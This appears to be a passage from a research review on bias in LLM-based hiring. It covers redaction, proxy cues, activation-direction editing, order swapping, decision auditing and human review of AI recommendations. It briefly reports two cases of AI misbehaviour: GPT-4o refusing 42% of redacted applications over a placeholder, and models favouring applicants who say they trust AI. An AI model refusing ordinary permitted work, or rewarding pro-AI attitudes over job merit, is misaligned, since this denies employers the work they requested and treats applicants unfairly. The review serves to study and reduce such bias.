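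GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter, so the audit left GPT-4o out of the redaction results. An ordinary label might avoid these refusals, but labels can also introduce bias. When Rozado always called the man "Candidate A" and the woman "Candidate B", models chose A 52.3% of the time. Random application numbers would be safer.

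Hiding only some of the gender cues helps less. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado asked 20 models to choose between a woman and a man for outcomes such as a promotion or a university place. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents gave both a gendered name and a gender field. Deleting only the gender field lowered this to 54.1%, so about two-thirds of the preference for women remained.

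In his hiring study, Rozado added pronouns to one of the two names in each pair, and models chose that applicant 53% of the time. The pronouns helped both men and women. An employer that removes names but leaves pronouns would keep an obvious sign of gender and might also favour applicants who list them.

Photographs are easy to remove and rarely show anything about ability. Removing them should avoid the larger direct effects they sometimes produced in the PopResume audit, and it prevents a vision-language model from judging an applicant's apparent age.

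### What the remaining text reveals

Even without a name, a resume can suggest the applicant's gender or ethnicity through languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities that employers usually leave in. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with 100 neutral resumes and 4,000 variants that used these clues to suggest different genders and ethnic groups in Singapore. They found that asking models to explain their choices may increase the bias.

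*Beyond the Name* measured how well models could identify an applicant's ethnic background when every resume listed the same language. Nine open models identified the background correctly 75.7% of the time from the descriptions of activities and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the subtlest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

However, this information had little effect on the scores. Comparisons between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants put any common ethnic effect below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every applicant, so their shortlisting rates could not differ between groups.

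Models sometimes use such clues. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to otherwise anonymous resumes. When the prompt described Meta's culture, models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of the cause, though the colleges also differ in prestige.

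Evidence from real applicants is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed personal details from the resumes in about 10,000 job applications and had nine general-purpose models score them. They counted a resume as selected if a model scored it at or above that model's median. The gender selected less often had a selection rate 85% to 99.7% of the other's, and the racial group selected least often had a rate 64% to 81% of the highest group's.

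These ratios may partly reflect differences in qualifications, because the resumes were not matched. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and were comparing the models with its product. That product had a ratio of 0.933 for gender and 0.957 for race. It did better than the models on race, but not always on gender.

### Hiding age

Age is harder to hide than gender because it shows in the work history. An employer can delete the birth date and graduation year, but an applicant who lists 31 years of work is clearly older than 35. Senior job titles and experience with outdated software can also roughly indicate age.

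Deleting the employment dates as well would hide more, but it would also remove useful information. While preparing the experiment on human review in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to rate work histories. The raters said they used the start and end dates to judge quality, so the researchers removed the dates to make the candidates more alike. An employer usually wants to know about such differences between candidates.

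One compromise is to show relevant experience only up to a limit. If the limit is "ten years or more", a 34-year-old who started work at 22 looks the same as a 60-year-old with 38 years of experience. A 55-year-old woman who spent eight years caring for children would also look the same as a 55-year-old man who worked throughout. The employer loses almost nothing if experience beyond ten years adds little in the job, but in jobs that reward long experience, the limit would take away a real advantage from older applicants.

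Masking could therefore help or hurt older applicants, depending on what a model rewards. The models Bone and colleagues tested penalised older applicants with thin profiles, so hiding graduation years should help them. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o mini scored older applicants with full careers slightly higher, so hiding their experience might lower their scores.

No published audit seems to have tested whether masking age changes how models treat older women and men. The best evidence is still the comparison of human employers in Neumark's *Age Discrimination in Hiring* (2020), where concealing age on the application only delayed discrimination until the interview. The detailed online applications show that it is possible to collect a lot of information without revealing age, at least to human readers. But masking age from a screening model may also only delay discrimination until the interview.

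### Editing the model's internal activity

Instead of hiding gender from the model, Karvonen and Marks remove much of its internal signal for gender. They find a direction in the model's activations, much as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, and then neutralise it. The method has four steps, shown here for gender:

1. Run the model on short, artificial decision scenarios about women and men, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *f* and *m*.
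2. Subtract *m* from *f*, divide each number by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable dimensions don't dominate, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction *u*.
3. Find the neutral point halfway between the two groups along that direction: *b* = ½ (*f* · *u* + *m* · *u*).
4. When the model reads a real resume, move each activation *v* to the neutral point: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

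Suppose there are only two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are *f* = (6, 2) and *m* = (3, 6). Their difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.6, −0.8). The women's average lies at 2 along this direction and the men's at −3, so their midpoint *b* is −0.5. If a resume produces (10, 5) under a woman's name and (7, 9) under a man's, the edit turns both into (8.5, 7). Later layers then receive the same input for both versions, and the component perpendicular to *u* is unchanged.

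Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every word of the prompt. The edit reduced the gaps in four open models, always to less than 2.5 percentage points and usually to less than 1. The directions came from artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real resumes and on the anonymous resumes with college affiliations.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges applicants, so any loss of accuracy in hiring decisions is less certain. A simpler edit, which sets the position along the direction to zero instead of the neutral point, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

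The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. It also can't restore experience missing from a resume, so it mainly addresses the direct effect of gender.

Karvonen and Marks did not test the method on age, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. One difficulty would be choosing the examples. If the scenarios about older people also described longer careers, the direction would partly represent experience, and the edit would remove information the employer needs.

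Gender and age may also overlap inside the model, as the embedding results suggest. Suppose *g* points towards "male", *a* points towards "old", and the cosine between them is *c*. Applying step 4 to both directions at once leaves the activation's position along *g* at

neutral point for gender − *c* × (original distance from the neutral point for age)

If *c* is 0.5 and an applicant is 2 units to the old side, the edit leaves that person 1 unit to the female side, so correcting for age would add a gender signal. Researchers could avoid this by first making the two directions perpendicular. Karvonen and Marks suggest a related extension, in which the edit would cover a set of demographic directions together.

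### Fixed criteria

Employers can also specify what a model should assess. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested this with another trait irrelevant to the job, an applicant's stated trust in AI, which models tended to reward. Requiring models to base each score on job-related evidence in the resume generally reduced this bias, though in some settings the results were unstable or the models overcorrected.

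Criteria can themselves introduce age bias. Anzenberg and colleagues gave the models six criteria, including one that gave more weight to recent experience. If two applicants each spent ten years in the same job, but one left last year and the other left eight years ago, this rule favors the first. The second is more likely to be older or returning from years of caring for family, so the rule could hurt older women in particular. It may still make sense in a field where skills become outdated quickly. The researchers also told the models not to judge applicants by a list of protected traits, which included gender and race but not age.

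### Scoring applicants more than once

When a model compares two applicants, an employer can ask twice, swapping the applicants' order the second time. In Rozado's study, averaging the two answers removes the models' preference for whoever came first, but they still choose the woman 56.9% of the time.

Allowing ties also helps. In *Beyond the Name*, most models overwhelmingly picked the first resume when they had to choose. Forced choices also produced a selection rate for one group that was only 39% of another's, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The resumes in each pair were nearly identical, so real applicants would tie less often. An employer would also need a fair way to break ties, such as a random draw.

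The employer could remove the effect of names by scoring each resume under several women's and men's names and averaging the results. If a resume scores 82 under women's names and 80 under men's, every applicant with that resume gets 81. This works whichever gender the model favours and avoids placeholders that a model might refuse, but it needs several times as many requests and leaves other clues to gender in place. None of these studies tested it as a hiring procedure, so the benefit is inferred from the arithmetic.

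Swapping ages is less straightforward, because only some birth dates would fit the rest of the career.

### Checking decisions by occupation

An employer also needs to check the results of these changes. Gaps that go in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled audit, so the employer should compare selection rates within each occupation, and separately for older women where there are enough of them. This only detects a problem, and someone still has to correct the decisions.

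Reviewing every decision takes too long, so it helps to start with the most suspicious ones. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked individual decisions by an estimate of how much bias had affected them. The top 5% contained 55% of the applicants whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% in a random sample of the same size. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed applicants, so reviewing the next 4% added only about five percentage points. Reviewing the whole top 5% would still miss 45% of them.

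### Human review

Most employers that use AI hiring tools already rely on people to catch the tools' mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of such organisations said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations. Their analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. The five included two white men, two equally qualified men from one other racial group, and one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants first chose without help and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias.

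Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, about 90% of choices favoured white candidates, compared with about 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With moderate bias, 74% of the AI's recommendations for high-status jobs favoured white candidates, and so did 75% of people's choices. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

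Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose against the stereotype. That result is uncertain because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Professionals did little better in the experiment reported in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" system ignored both. The researchers warned participants that relying on the biased system could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it just as often as the fair one. The fair system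 reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so improving the advice helped more than warning the participants.

Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the hiring system's accuracy in predicting who would do well on an arithmetic task from 91.3% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. The "fair" system still used age, so it could have discriminated against older applicants.

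Other experiments suggest that people correct some bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), participants changed ethnically biased scores more often than unbiased ones, although about 60% of those who saw biased scores didn't report noticing the bias. They may have noticed that individual scores looked wrong without seeing the pattern.

The way people review applicants also matters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. In *The application of AI in digital HRM* (2024), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues found that people chose better applicants when they looked at more of the available information. Stressing their responsibility or explaining the AI's weaknesses did not change this relationship.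 Asking reviewers to judge an applicant before they see the AI's score therefore seems more promising than another warning, though these experiments didn't test it directly.

More human discretion doesn't always improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test made worse hires on average. The paper recommends comparing people working alone with people who see an AI prediction, with and without supporting evidence, and checking whether they defer to the AI more for some groups. The experiment could also vary applicants' age and gender to test whether reviewers correct recommendations biased against older women.

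The table compares the evidence for each change.

| Change | Outcome measured | Size of effect | Side effects or limits | Age tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore gender | Score gap on Japanese resumes | From 0.162 to 0.137 points; could be chance | Llama began to favour women significantly | No |
| Anti-bias prompts with realistic context | Gaps in interview rates by race and gender | Gaps of up to 12 points remained | Written reasoning did not reveal the bias | No |
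| Removing names | Score gap on Japanese resumes | Removed 0.135 of 0.139 points | GPT-4o refused 42% of requests; other clues remain in real resumes | No |
| Concealing age until the interview | Interviews and job offers from human employers | Removed the interview gap but not the offer gap | Discrimination can reappear at the interview | Yes, but not with models |
| Editing race and gender directions | Gaps in interview rates by race and gender | Gaps below 2.5 points, usually below 1 | Knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points; needs internal access | No |
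| Scores tied to job-related evidence | Preference for applicants who trust AI | Generally smaller | Unstable or overcorrected in some settings | No |
| Averaging over both orders | Choice between two applicants | Removes the first applicant's 13.5-point advantage; women's 6.9-point advantage remains | Twice as many requests | No |
| Averaging over swapped names | None yet | Should remove the direct effect of the name | Several times as many requests | No |
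| Checking each position separately | Adverse impact against Black applicants | Found in 10.6% of positions, but not in pooled data | Detects gaps without correcting them; small groups are hard to test | No |
| Human review of biased advice | Choices between white and non-white men | Up to about 90% of choices followed the bias | Reviewers can add biases of their own | No |
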